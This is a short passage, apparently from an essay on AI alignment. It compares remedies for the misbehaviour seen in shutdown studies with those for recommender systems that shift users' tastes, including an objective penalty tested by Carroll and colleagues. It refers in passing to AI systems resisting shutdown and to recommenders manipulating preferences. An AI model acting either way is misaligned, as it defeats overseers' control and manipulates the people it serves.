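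A clearer instruction was the most effective remedy in the shutdown studies, but it is not an option for most narrow optimizers. A recommender that only ranks items cannot follow an instruction to leave people's tastes alone. Its operator has to change what it can show or what it is scored on, for example by adding a penalty like the one Carroll and colleagues tested.
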